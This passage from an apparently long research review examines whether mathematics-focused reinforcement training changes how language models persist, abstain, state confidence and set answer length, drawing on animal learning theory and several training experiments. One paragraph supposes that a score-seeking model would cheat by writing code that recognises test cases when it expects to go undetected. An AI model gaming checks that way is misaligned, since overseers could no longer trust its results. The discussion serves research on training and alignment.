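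A longer programme did no better. *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value* found no reliable change in how much people valued physical effort or in how much they exerted on a different physical task. *Regular Exercise Enhances Task-Based Industriousness in Laboratory Rats* reports the opposite for rats. Effort therefore transfers under some conditions, but the effect is small in the best human studies and often fails to appear when the tasks are very different. The animal and human studies alone give little reason to expect that effort on algebra would spread to every question a model receives.

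### Partial reinforcement

Once food stops, a rat that got it after only some of its runs usually keeps running longer than a rat that got it after every run. Psychologists use "partial reinforcement" for the first schedule and "extinction" for the period without food. The result surprised early researchers, who expected more frequent rewards to make behaviour last longer.

Abram Amsel used frustration to explain why rats keep running longer in extinction, when food no longer comes, if they were previously fed on only some runs. A rat that has come to expect food is frustrated when it finds none, and after a while the runway itself makes the rat anticipate frustration. Under partial reinforcement, the rat sometimes runs in that state and finds food, so frustration becomes a cue for running. A rat that has always found food is first frustrated in extinction, and soon stops because it has never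 learned to run while frustrated.

In John Capaldi's explanation, the order of trials matters because a rat starts each run remembering how the last one ended. If an unrewarded run comes before a rewarded one, the rat finds food while remembering failure, so the memory of failure becomes a signal to run. If the unrewarded run always comes last in the day, with a long gap before the next run, this pairing would be weak, and the rat should give up sooner even though it has received food equally often.

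Eisenberger accepts that both processes contribute, but neither was meant to explain persistence at a different task. In one experiment he describes, rats had to run along a runway either 15 times or once for each portion of food. All of them then learned to press a lever that rewarded every press. When the rewards stopped, the rats that had made 15 runs per portion kept pressing for longer. Amsel later extended his theory to cover such transfer by proposing that animals learn to persist through any kind of disruption. Eisenberger objects that long waits for free food should then also make rats choose hard work more often, which they did not do in his experiments.

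These explanations fit language models poorly. During standard RLVR on single questions, a model starts each response from the same prompt, with no record of how its previous responses scored. It therefore lacks the memory of failure that Capaldi's theory requires. There is also no evidence that models feel frustrated.

A single reasoning trace offers a closer parallel. Suppose a model tries to factor an expression, reaches a contradiction, then tries a substitution and gets the right answer. GRPO makes every token of that response more likely, including those that continued after the contradiction. If the model had stopped at the contradiction, it would have received no reward. Capaldi thought this order of failure followed by success was important, and here the model can read the failure in its own trace. Coding agents fit the pattern even better because they see their tests fail and then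 try again.

Extinction, in which a rat gives up after enough unrewarded runs, has no good equivalent in models. A released model's parameters normally stay fixed during use, so it cannot unlearn a habit when rewards stop. Even continued training might not help, because plain GRPO makes no update when every attempt in a group fails. The model could therefore keep failing indefinitely without becoming more likely to stop.

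### Telling habits from goals

A rat may press a lever because it wants the food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. Outcome devaluation distinguishes between these two causes. The experimenter trains the rat to press for a particular food, then makes that food unattractive away from the lever, for instance by letting the rat eat it and giving an injection that causes nausea. The rat then returns to the lever, which must deliver no food during this test, because otherwise the rat could learn afresh that pressing leads to something unpleasant.

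If a rat whose food has been devalued presses the lever less than a rat whose food is still attractive, it must be using its knowledge of what the lever produces and of the food's current value, and psychologists call its behaviour goal-directed. If it presses just as much, they call the behaviour a habit. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic demonstration with rats in 1981. Adams then found that devaluation reduced pressing after 100 rewarded presses but not after 500, which suggests that the same action can begin as goal-directed and become a habit with practice.

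Learned industriousness makes the test harder to interpret. If effort has become pleasant in itself, a rat could keep working after the food has lost its value, and the test would class its behavior as habitual. Whether this happens depends on what the rat has learned. *Training Willpower*, a review of ways to strengthen self-control, describes Eisenberger's theory as one in which the feeling of effort raises the expectation of a large reward. On that reading, devaluing the food should also reduce the effort.

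For a model, the obvious equivalent is to make the outcome worthless in the prompt. A researcher could give it a hard integral and state truthfully that a program will discard the answer. If the model works as long as it does without that statement, it isn't working to have the answer used. But the statement may act as a hint to be brief, and a model that shortened its work to comply would appear goal-directed. The model's work may also be directed at another outcome, such as a correct solution, which the statement doesn't devalue. A convincing test would have to devalue several possible outcomes one at a time, without suggesting how long the answer should be.

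### Where the analogy with models breaks down

Eisenberger's theory assumes an initial aversion to effort. RLVR usually doesn't penalize a model for using more tokens, so *k* in the formula above is zero. A base model also has no obvious tendency towards least effort, since the text it learned from determines how much it writes. It may imitate human shortcuts, such as leaving the rest of a proof to the reader, but that doesn't mean it finds work unpleasant. If there was no aversion to begin with, training can't have reduced it, and the theory would apply to models only in a stronger form, in which effort starts neutral and gains positive value.

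Some developers subtract points for length during training, but this penalty only changes which responses become more likely. It doesn't show that the model has anything like the sensation of effort that acquires reward value in Eisenberger's theory. Inzlicht and colleagues also distinguish effort, which is how intensely someone works, from the difficulty of the task, and trace length partly reflects difficulty.

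RLVR also rewards correctness, not effort. Eisenberger's students could solve complex anagrams only by working at them, so effort and reward went together. Under RLVR, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful derivation. Clay and colleagues argue that paying people only for success may teach them to avoid effort. Hard tasks take more effort and fail more often, so people come to associate effort with failure, and effort becomes a secondary punishment. Kraus and colleagues describe an experiment that compared payment for effort with payment for performance, the condition that RLVR resembles. The people paid for effort later chose harder tasks than those paid for performance, though the difference was smaller than in comparisons with random payment.

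GRPO removes some of this discouragement. Suppose a model writes about 500 tokens per response on an easy problem and is right seven times in eight, but writes about 5,000 on a hard problem and is right one time in eight. A student rewarded for each correct answer would notice that long work earns an average of 0.125 per attempt and short work 0.875. GRPO compares each response only with others to the same problem, so the difference in average reward between the two problems creates no pressure against long work.

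Even if a reward favoured effort, that would not tell us what a model had come to value. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward in this kind of training is a signal that changes a network, not necessarily a goal the network learns to pursue. In one of his examples, a trainer rewards an agent whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever computations were active at the time, which probably concerned the rubbish and the bin rather than the reward. By the same reasoning, a reward for correct mathematics answers strengthens whatever computations led to them. Those computations might include checking each step and trying another method after a failure, without representing effort or reward.

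Redwood Research's behavioral selection model is a way of working out which motivations would survive training. It treats an AI model as a collection of cognitive patterns, each of which gains influence when it causes behaviour that training reinforces. A model that valued effort, one that wanted a high score and one that just had a habit of answering might all write the same 5,000-token solution, and they would all receive the same reward.

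When several motivations fit the training data equally well, which one a model ends up with depends on other factors, such as how common each already was after earlier training and how simple each is for a network to represent. This probably favours the answering habit, because earlier training has already given models many examples of people working through questions and answering them, and RLVR would only need to strengthen that style. Enough varied training could still overcome this initial advantage.

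### What each explanation predicts

Identical behaviour in training leaves room for different behaviour elsewhere. The table compares a model after RLVR with the same model before it.

| Situation | Learned industriousness | Goal-based explanation | Answering-habit explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort known not to pay | Works longer than before, even on unfamiliar kinds of task | Stops once it believes that more work won't bring the outcome | Carries on if the prompt looks like a question to be answered |
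| Equal reward for high or low effort | Accepts more effort than before; chooses it outright only if effort has positive value | Takes the route more likely to succeed; indifferent if the chances are equal | Works in its usual style, whatever the payoffs |
| Success rate during training | Persists most if success often required hard work | Persists according to its estimated chance of success | Answers most readily after training on problems where attempts usually beat abstentions |
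| Free choice between easy and hard tasks | Chooses hard tasks more often than before | Chooses easy tasks unless hard ones pay more | Has no preference for difficulty as such; follows wording and familiarity |

Useless effort is the best test of the goal-based explanation. Suppose a model has proved that a puzzle has no solution and knows that no answer can score. If it works in order to score, it should stop there. If it tries combinations for another 20,000 tokens, either effort has value for it or it is following a habit. The test depends on good evidence of what the model believes, because a model that wrongly thinks a solution exists has good reason to continue. A model may also recheck its proof to be thorough, so researchers would have to look at what the extra tokens contain.

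When rewards are equal, a model that chooses the short route is no evidence against learned industriousness in its original form, because Eisenberger's animals should also prefer easy work for the same reward. But if using tokens carries no penalty, the model has no reason to prefer the short route either. Researchers could make tokens scarce by giving the model a limited number to use across several tasks, then offer a larger reward for a longer task. Learned industriousness predicts that the model will accept a lower reward per token after training than before. A model that only maximizes its total score should accept a lower rate only if it has tokens to spare.

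*Effort paradox redux*, a chapter on effort in social life, warns that reward maximisation might fully explain why people seek effort. The same could be true of models. If long reasoning has usually raised the chance of a correct answer, a model optimising for correct answers will reason at length in most situations. It will seem to value effort unless it is tested on cases where length clearly doesn't help.

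Partial reinforcement and the answering habit predict opposite effects of success rate. Partial reinforcement suggests that training on problems the model seldom solves will produce the most persistence. GRPO, however, discourages each abstention more strongly on easier problems, although the model probably abstains less often on those. In a group of eight, a lone "I don't know" has an advantage of −0.38 when one answer is correct and −2.65 when seven are. If training on easy problems reduced abstention more than training on hard ones, that would favour the answering habit over an effect like partial reinforcement.

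Eisenberger's paired anagrams suggest a sharper experiment. Researchers could train two copies of a model to the same overall success rate, one on problems that reward long work and the other on a mixture of very easy and impossible ones. Learned industriousness predicts that the first copy will persist longer on other tasks. But the same result would follow if that copy had only picked up a habit of writing at length, because long responses would have earned its rewards. With plain GRPO, the second copy would also learn nothing from problems it always or never solved, so the two copies would differ in how much they had learned as well as what.

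A free choice between tasks avoids some of these problems, because a habit of working through whatever question is in the prompt doesn't explain why a model would pick a hard question over an easy one. The options would have to carry equal rewards and come from a subject unlike the training problems. Otherwise, a model trained on competition mathematics might choose the harder option only because it looks more familiar. Models are also trained on a great deal of human writing that praises challenges, which could produce a stated preference for hard problems without any effort training. As with Clay's students, only a change relative to the untrained comparison would be evidence of transfer.

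The explanations also differ in what they predict about cheating. In a study Eisenberger describes, students who had solved difficult problems later falsely claimed fewer solutions to almost impossible anagrams than students who had solved easy problems or none. If RLVR made effort rewarding in the same way, a trained model should become less inclined to take shortcuts, such as writing code that recognises the test cases. If the model instead seeks a high score, it should take such shortcuts whenever it predicts that they will go undetected. The answering habit makes only one clear prediction, that a model will repeat whatever shortcuts succeeded in training.

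## Training experiments on the willingness to say "I don't know"

The most direct way to learn whether mathematics training makes a model less willing to admit ignorance is to ask it the same unanswerable questions before and after. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, did this with four small open models. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were base models, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions. (The number before "B" is the parameter count in billions.)

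### Abstention after mathematics training

Shi and colleagues trained each model with PPO for 200 steps on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition problems with known answers. They added an instruction to every question telling the model to write "I don't know" in the answer box if it didn't know the answer. The reward depended only on correctness, so the models received no reward for abstaining.

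The three test sets contained only unanswerable questions. One had 600 math word problems from UMWP, and another had 246 altered math competition problems. The third, SelfAware, had 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. SelfAware is the test of transfer because its questions have nothing to do with math.

Abstention fell in all four models on all three sets. On UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the questions before training and 8% after. On SelfAware, Qwen2.5-7B and the Llama model ended at 1%, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 9% and the 1.5B model at 16%. These final figures are low partly because the models started low. Averaged over the three sets, no model abstained on more than about a fifth of the questions before training. The headline reduction of more than 80% is relative, so a fall from 10% to 1% would count as a 90% reduction.

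One of the altered problems shows how a trained model can give a definite answer when the question doesn't determine one. Someone writes a set of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. Which number did they erase? The original problem added that the integers start at 1, which means they run from 1 to 69 and the erased number is 7. Without that fact, a model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Erasing 37 from the numbers 27 to 44 does leave the stated average, but the altered question gives no reason to assume 18 numbers rather than 69.

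Shi and colleagues counted a response as an abstention only if the answer box contained the exact phrase "I don't know". A response explaining that nobody knows where any aliens are, with "none" in the box, would have counted as a failure. The test questions also used the same answer box and added instruction as the training problems, so a model could have learned to ignore that particular instruction. An ordinary question, such as a dog owner's question about a dose, wouldn't include it. The experiment is therefore good evidence of transfer to a new subject, but weaker evidence of transfer to ordinary conversation.

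A model can carry habits about what to submit as its answer from mathematics training into other subjects. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematics-trained model that often worked out the right answer to a non-mathematical question, then submitted an apparently random number. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against arbitrary numbers raised its accuracy outside mathematics from 43.8% to 49.8%. This model had first learned from worked examples, and its reward did not depend on correctness alone, so it isn't directly comparable to the models above. Still, of the three explanations, only an answering habit fits this error well, because a model pursuing correct answers would have submitted the one it had found, and writing a random number takes no effort.

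### Adding problems with no answer

Shi and colleagues then tried to undo this damage. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, rewrite DeepScaleR problems to make them unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact or making a quantity vague. They replaced 10% of the training problems with these and gave a reward of 1 on them only for "I don't know". The training data contained no unanswerable factual questions.

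| Model | SelfAware abstention, standard training | SelfAware abstention, 10% unanswerable | UMWP abstention, standard training | UMWP abstention, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 94% | 1% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% | 99% | 8% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1% | 70% | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% | 35% | 0% | 4% |

So abstention learned on mathematics also carries over to factual questions, at least as strongly as the habit of answering does. The smallest model gained 19 points on SelfAware although it had hardly learned to abstain on mathematics. It needed more unanswerable problems, and when they made up 30% of its training problems, its average abstention rate over the three sets reached about 90%. Replacing only 1% of the problems with unanswerable ones had little effect on any model.

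The two instruction-trained models often reached their final level within 50 steps. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, that was only about 5,000 attempts at such problems. This speed suggests that the models could already notice missing information to some extent, and that standard training had mainly changed how they responded to it.

SelfAware can't show whether the repaired models still answer factual questions that do have answers. They may decline those too, because indiscriminate abstention can also spread from one subject to another. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used imitation to teach a model to say "I don't know" to factual questions beyond its knowledge. The model then declined 91.3% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, although the original model had solved 83% of the set. Shi and colleagues' models avoided this on mathematics, where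 they still solved most of the problems they had solved before.

They did lose some accuracy. The largest losses came on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems:

| Model | AMC23 accuracy, standard training | AMC23 accuracy, 10% unanswerable | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 47% | −8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57% | 50% | −7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15% | 12% | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 57% | 47% | −10 |

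There are so few problems that ten points equals four of them, although averaging over eight runs removes some of the noise. On GSM8K, a set of 1,320 grade-school problems, losses ranged from 0 to 5 points. On MATH-500, which is harder, only the Llama model lost accuracy (3 points). Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy more. At a 50% share, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 55% to 45%.

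Faulty training problems may explain some of the loss. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewritten problems and judged 87% to be properly unanswerable. Some of the rest still had solutions, so training sometimes rewarded "I don't know" on problems the model could have solved.

### A smaller effect in Tulu 3

The developers of Tulu 3 released a copy of the model from each stage of training, so researchers can separate the effect of RLVR from that of the earlier stages. The developers first trained a Llama 3.1 base model to imitate example responses. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. The last stage was RLVR, with mathematics problems and instructions that a program could check, such as a required format. Kirichenko and colleagues ran their abstention benchmark on every copy, at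 two model sizes.

| After this stage | Abstention recall, 8B | Abstention recall, 70B | Accuracy, 8B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 49% | 42% | 50% |
| Imitation | 43% | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| Preference training | 53% | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| RLVR | 51% | 66% | 75% | 79% |

RLVR lowered abstention recall by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 point in the larger. Preference training had just raised it by 10 points in both, so the finished models abstained more often than their base models. Released reasoning models showed much larger losses on the same benchmark, but those comparisons don't isolate RLVR.

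On questions that leave out a necessary fact, like the one about the dog's dose, the 8B model's recall dropped sharply during the imitation stage, though the averages hide this. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the example responses included too few questions of this kind. A finished model's tendency to invent the missing weight may therefore come more from the examples it imitated than from any reward.

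A drop of 1 or 2 points is hard to interpret. It appeared at both model sizes, but each had only one training run, and the language model's judgments of the responses differed from people's on 12% of a sample. The RLVR stage also hardly changed accuracy, so it may have been too little training to change much else. Some of the earlier gains may be inflated because Tulu 3's training data included examples from CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's sources. This matters less for the RLVR comparison, since both copies had already been trained on those examples.

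Several differences may explain why Shi and colleagues found a near-total loss of abstention while the Tulu 3 comparison found a smaller one. Shi and colleagues trained their models only on mathematics, and every training prompt offered an "I don't know" option that never earned a reward. Their scoring also required an exact phrase, while the judge in the Tulu 3 comparison accepted any clear expression of uncertainty. A model can stop using the phrase and still point out that the dog's weight is missing. The smaller estimate of the loss probably applies better to a mixed training programme like Tulu 3's.

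### Changing the reward for abstention

Comparing a model before and after RLVR doesn't show which part of the training reduced abstention. Wei and colleagues therefore ran the same GRPO training with different rewards. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, so their experiment concerns the reward more than transfer from mathematics. One version gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know", which under GRPO amounts to a correctness-only reward. The other version still gave −1 for a wrong answer but gave 0 for an abstention.

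Before training, the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model abstained on 14.8% of questions, averaged over CRAG and three other factual question sets. Training with the correctness-only reward reduced this to zero, while training with the three-valued reward raised it to 48.5%. A Qwen model of similar size went from 15.9% to 0.8% with the correctness-only reward and to 68.5% with the three-valued reward. The two rewards differed only in how they scored abstentions, so this must have caused the difference in results.

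Both effects carried over to factual datasets not used in training. The clearest case is MuSiQue, whose questions require a model to combine several facts. Before training, the Llama model abstained on 24.8% of them and got 10.5% right. After correctness-only training, it never abstained, and got 16.4% right and 83.6% wrong. After training with the three-valued reward, it abstained on 75.8%, and got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong. The penalty prevented many errors, but it also halved the number of correct answers compared with the correctness-only reward.

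Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstention while keeping the rewards of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If the reward for abstaining is *a*, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. The table shows this threshold next to the Llama model's results on CRAG, this time with retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Guessing pays above | Abstained | Wrong | Correct |
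|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (correctness-only) | 0% | 0.2% | 39.5% | 60.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 57.7% |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 56.6% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 50.5% |

Abstention rises with the threshold, as the theory predicts. Raising the reward from −1 to −0.5 removed about a third of the errors and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Raising it to 0 reduced errors by another 7.5 points and accuracy by only 1.1 points. Raising it further to 0.5 was a worse trade-off, since accuracy fell by 6.1 points and errors by only 3.6 points.

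Training on facts had a small effect on mathematics. With the three-valued reward, the share of GSM8K problems on which the Llama model abstained rose from 0.7% to 2.7%, while its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. Unlike the model that learned to abstain by imitation, it didn't start declining problems it could solve.

A bare "I don't know" is still not very useful to the dog's owner, who needs to know that the weight is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a reward that, on unanswerable questions, favours responses that both abstain and correctly explain what is missing or wrong. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with this reward improved at both on several test sets, including SelfAware, and kept its performance on answerable questions.

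### Confidence during training

A model that stops abstaining may have become more confident in its answers, or it may be answering despite being as unsure as before. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR with GRPO and estimated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its own tokens. Mean confidence on problems from the 2024 AIME rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. Because the test covered only mathematics, it does not show whether the increase transfers to other domains.

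The training method explains some of this rise. Ma and colleagues prove that a model can get the highest possible reward by giving all its probability to a single correct response. Training therefore pushes the model to produce the same text every time, which raises token probabilities even if the extra certainty is only about wording.

Calibration improved by one measure and worsened by another. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Over five mathematics benchmarks, this error fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. Ma and colleagues also measured overconfidence by including only the groups where confidence exceeded accuracy, and that error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

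The result reverses when the model states its confidence in words. By that measure, overconfidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363. But stated confidence also became less informative. Before training, a randomly chosen correct answer had about a 61% chance of carrying higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. After training, that fell to 53%, where 50% would be chance. The same figure for token-based confidence fell from 80% to 75%. This loss probably matters more for abstention than the average level of confidence does, because a model can't decline the right questions if it is equally sure of all its answers.

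Ma and colleagues repeated the training with programming problems. Overconfidence rose on all three coding benchmarks, from 0.478 to 0.522 on one version of LiveCodeBench and by smaller amounts on the other two. Here too, the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems.

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 15,000 mathematics problems with a correctness-only reward, then asked how confident it was in its answers to questions on trivia, common sense, science and other non-mathematical subjects. After training, its average calibration error on these questions had risen from 0.45 to 0.49, while its error on mathematics had fallen from 0.39 to 0.26.

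A second run, with training on the factual questions of HotpotQA, raised the error on other tasks from 0.40 to 0.46. But the same training barely changed the error of two more models, which stayed at 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B and went from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. In the original comparison, the base model normally wrote its confidence as part of its response, while the trained model had to complete a sentence added after its answer. This difference could account for a few points. All three models were badly overconfident even before training. The evidence that RLVR makes calibration worse on unfamiliar tasks is therefore thin, and much weaker than the evidence that it reduces abstention.

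### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of rewarding abstention, Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with every answer, and rewarded it by

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). A correct answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one given with 90% confidence loses 0.81, but with 10% confidence it loses only 0.01.

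They prove that a model does best under this reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is *p*, the average reward is *p*², which is above zero whenever *p* is. A guess with any chance of being right therefore still earns more on average than an answer that is certain to be wrong, even one given with zero confidence. RLCR keeps the incentive to guess but also gives the model a reason to say that it is guessing.

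After training on mathematics, the RLCR model had an average calibration error of 0.25 on other tasks, compared with 0.49 for the model trained with the correctness-only reward. The RLCR model was almost equally accurate on mathematics (72.7% compared with 72.9%) and slightly less accurate on other tasks (50.9% compared with 52.5%). Calibration therefore partly transfers from mathematics to other subjects, much as abstention did in the work of Shi and colleagues, though an error of 0.25 is still large.

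The reward mattered more than the prompt. When Damani and colleagues asked the HotpotQA model trained with the correctness-only reward to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence, its error on other tasks fell only from 0.46 to 0.39. The RLCR model had an error of 0.26 even when they told it to skip that analysis.

They also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error. Its calibration error on other tasks was 0.35, worse than RLCR's 0.21 but better than the correctness-only model's 0.46. They were more concerned that a model trained this way might stop attempting hard problems and so never learn to solve them. Under RLCR, a failed attempt made with low confidence receives almost no penalty, so the model can keep trying problems it expects to get wrong.

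Ma and colleagues found that RLCR can reduce accuracy on hard problems. In their experiments, Qwen3-8B scored 32.8% on the 2024 AIME when trained with RLCR, and 40.0% when trained with GRPO and also required to state its confidence. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the gap was under 1 percentage point. They attribute the problem to a conflict between training for accuracy and training for calibration. Making correct responses more likely also tends to make an overconfident model more confident, while better calibration requires making it less confident.

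Their solution is to reward the two parts of a response separately. The reasoning and answer receive the ordinary correctness reward. The tokens that state the confidence receive a reward for matching a mixture of the response's own result and its group's success rate. The group's rate, which is 25% if two of eight responses are correct, is a steadier target than a single right or wrong answer. This method scored 41.6% on the AIME problems, and its average calibration error over the five benchmarks was 0.128, compared with 0.372 for the GRPO model's stated confidence.

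## Training experiments on the length of answers outside mathematics

Mathematics training can make a model less willing to say "I don't know" to unrelated questions. Researchers can only tell whether it also makes the model write more before it answers by counting tokens on the same prompts before and after training, or by comparing models trained from the same starting point. In these comparisons, models trained on mathematics wrote more on some science and logic questions and less on others, and in one test of everyday requests the typical answer became a third shorter.

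### Everyday requests

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, used the same PPO procedure to train copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 5,000 prompts each. Only the prompts and the reward differed. One copy, Math-RLVR, was trained on competition problems and rewarded only for correctness. Another, Chat-RM, was trained on open-ended requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, and rewarded using a reward model, a separate network that predicts which responses people would prefer. The training weighted every token in a batch equally, which avoids the length bias in GRPO's original formula.

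Mathematics answers hardly changed in length. On MATH500, the base model's median was 466 tokens, and the medians of all the trained models, including Math-RLVR and Chat-RM, were between 433 and 557. The table shows token counts on two sets of everyday requests, AlpacaEval and the more demanding Arena-Hard.

| Training prompts | Reward | AlpacaEval, median | Arena-Hard, median | Arena-Hard, mean | Arena-Hard answers at the token limit |
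|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 668 | 613 | 1,444 | 25.6% |
| Mathematics (Math-RLVR) | Correct answer | 434–440 | 734 | 861 | 3.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 400 | 698 | 759 | 1.4% |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 665 | 892 | 1,005 | 1.8% |
| Chat (Chat-RM) | Reward model | 729 | 970 | 1,062 | 1.4% |

(The AlpacaEval entry for Math-RLVR is a range that also covers a model trained on checkable questions from several subjects.)

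On AlpacaEval, Math-RLVR's median answer was about a third shorter than the base model's, while Chat-RM's was 9% longer. The reward model alone did not cause the lengthening, because the copy trained with it on mathematics prompts wrote the shortest answers of all. Answers grew longer as the share of open-ended prompts rose. A request for travel advice leaves more room than a competition problem for elaboration, which a reward model may score highly. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) also reports that answers to general tasks grew steadily longer under a model-based reward. It used a penalty to discourage longer answers unless the reasoning grew with them.

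On Arena-Hard, Math-RLVR's median answer was 20% longer than the base model's, but its mean was 40% shorter. The base model's mean was inflated by the quarter of its answers that ran to the limit of 4,096 tokens. Without answers that reached the limit, the base model's mean would be about 530 tokens and Math-RLVR's about 750. Some of that increase may come from requests where the base model failed to stop and Math-RLVR gave a long but finished answer. Mathematics training seems to have taught the model to finish its answers, and the typical finished answer became longer on Arena-Hard and shorter on the other set of requests.

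The experiment provides little evidence about very long reasoning. Yin and colleagues capped responses at 3,072 tokens during training and did not use a separate thinking mode. The model's mathematics answers never became much longer, so training created no new habit of long mathematical work that could have spread to other requests.

### Science and logic questions

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, found clearer increases in answer length on questions that call for reasoning. They tested models that another group had trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for not putting the answer in a box. That group trained one of these models from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B without an imitation stage first. The table gives this model's average response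 length and accuracy.

| Test | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 942 | 408 | 91.4% | 90.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 1,291 | 535 | 53.5% | 81.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 794 | 1,124 | 44.4% | 48.5% |
| LogiQA (logical reading) | 673 | 1,277 | 26.6% | 35.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 215 | 525 | 59.5% | 70.7% |
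| HumanEval (programming) | 365 | 526 | 64.0% | 67.1% |

Responses got longer on all four tests outside mathematics, and more than doubled in length on school science. This is the best evidence here that RLVR on mathematics can lengthen answers elsewhere. But the same training cut the length of mathematics answers by more than half, so the model can't have learned to write more on mathematics and carried that over. It more likely learned one way of answering, a worked solution followed by a final answer, and applied it everywhere. This explanation fits the results better than learned industriousness does, because such a habit would shorten rambling mathematics answers and lengthen science answers that had given little more than the chosen option.

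Two general-purpose Qwen models showed smaller and less regular changes. Average length on GPQA rose from 739 to 966 tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 469 to 819 in the 32-billion-parameter model. On LogiQA it rose by 7% in the smaller model and 1% in the larger, and on ARC-Challenge it fell in both. On HumanEval it more than doubled in the smaller model and fell by 59% in the larger. Zhou and colleagues say that models with these names had some imitation training first, so these comparisons may not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. All three models wrote more on both GPQA and LogiQA, but the increase was sizeable in all three only on GPQA, where many questions need calculations like those in mathematics problems.

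Length could carry over between subjects if one small change to a network's parameters controlled it everywhere. *Magistral* (2025), a report on reasoning models from the French company Mistral, describes something close to this. The developers shifted the parameters of a model trained by reinforcement learning alone in various directions, and found one along which response length and reward rose together. Between 1,500 and 8,000 tokens, reward grew with the logarithm of length, so going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens raised reward about as much as going from 4,000 to 8,000. They measured this on a single batch of 512 prompts, scored in the same way as in training. This measurement does not show whether the same direction also lengthens an email or a recipe.

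### Imitation carries length further

Models trained to imitate long mathematics solutions lengthen their answers outside mathematics far more than models trained by reinforcement learning do. Zhou and colleagues tested LIMO, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate only 817 long mathematics solutions. Its average response grew from 443 tokens to 3,990 on GPQA and from 414 to 2,303 on LogiQA. Accuracy rose on all six tests outside mathematics.

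Another model, s1.1, was trained to imitate 1,000 long solutions, mostly to mathematics problems. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite those solutions to an average of about 419 tokens and trained the same starting model on the short versions. The questions were identical, so the difference between the two models must come from the length and style of the solutions.

| Test | Tokens before training | After long solutions | After short solutions |
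|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 496 | 2,942 | 392 |
| GPQA | 443 | 4,318 | 312 |
| LogiQA | 414 | 3,854 | 208 |
| ARC-Challenge | 254 | 1,856 | 172 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 683 | 2,971 | 529 |
| CRUX (predicting what code does) | 167 | 2,359 | 307 |
| HumanEval | 173 | 295 | 226 |

Neither model received rewards for its own attempts, so long answers can spread from mathematics to logic puzzles without effort having become rewarding. If a released model was trained with both imitation and reinforcement, imitation may explain most of its long answers on unrelated questions.

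Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated correct solutions from a larger Qwen model, and the other learned by GRPO with correctness as the only reward. To study word choice, the researchers had each trained model write a response and checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token at that point.

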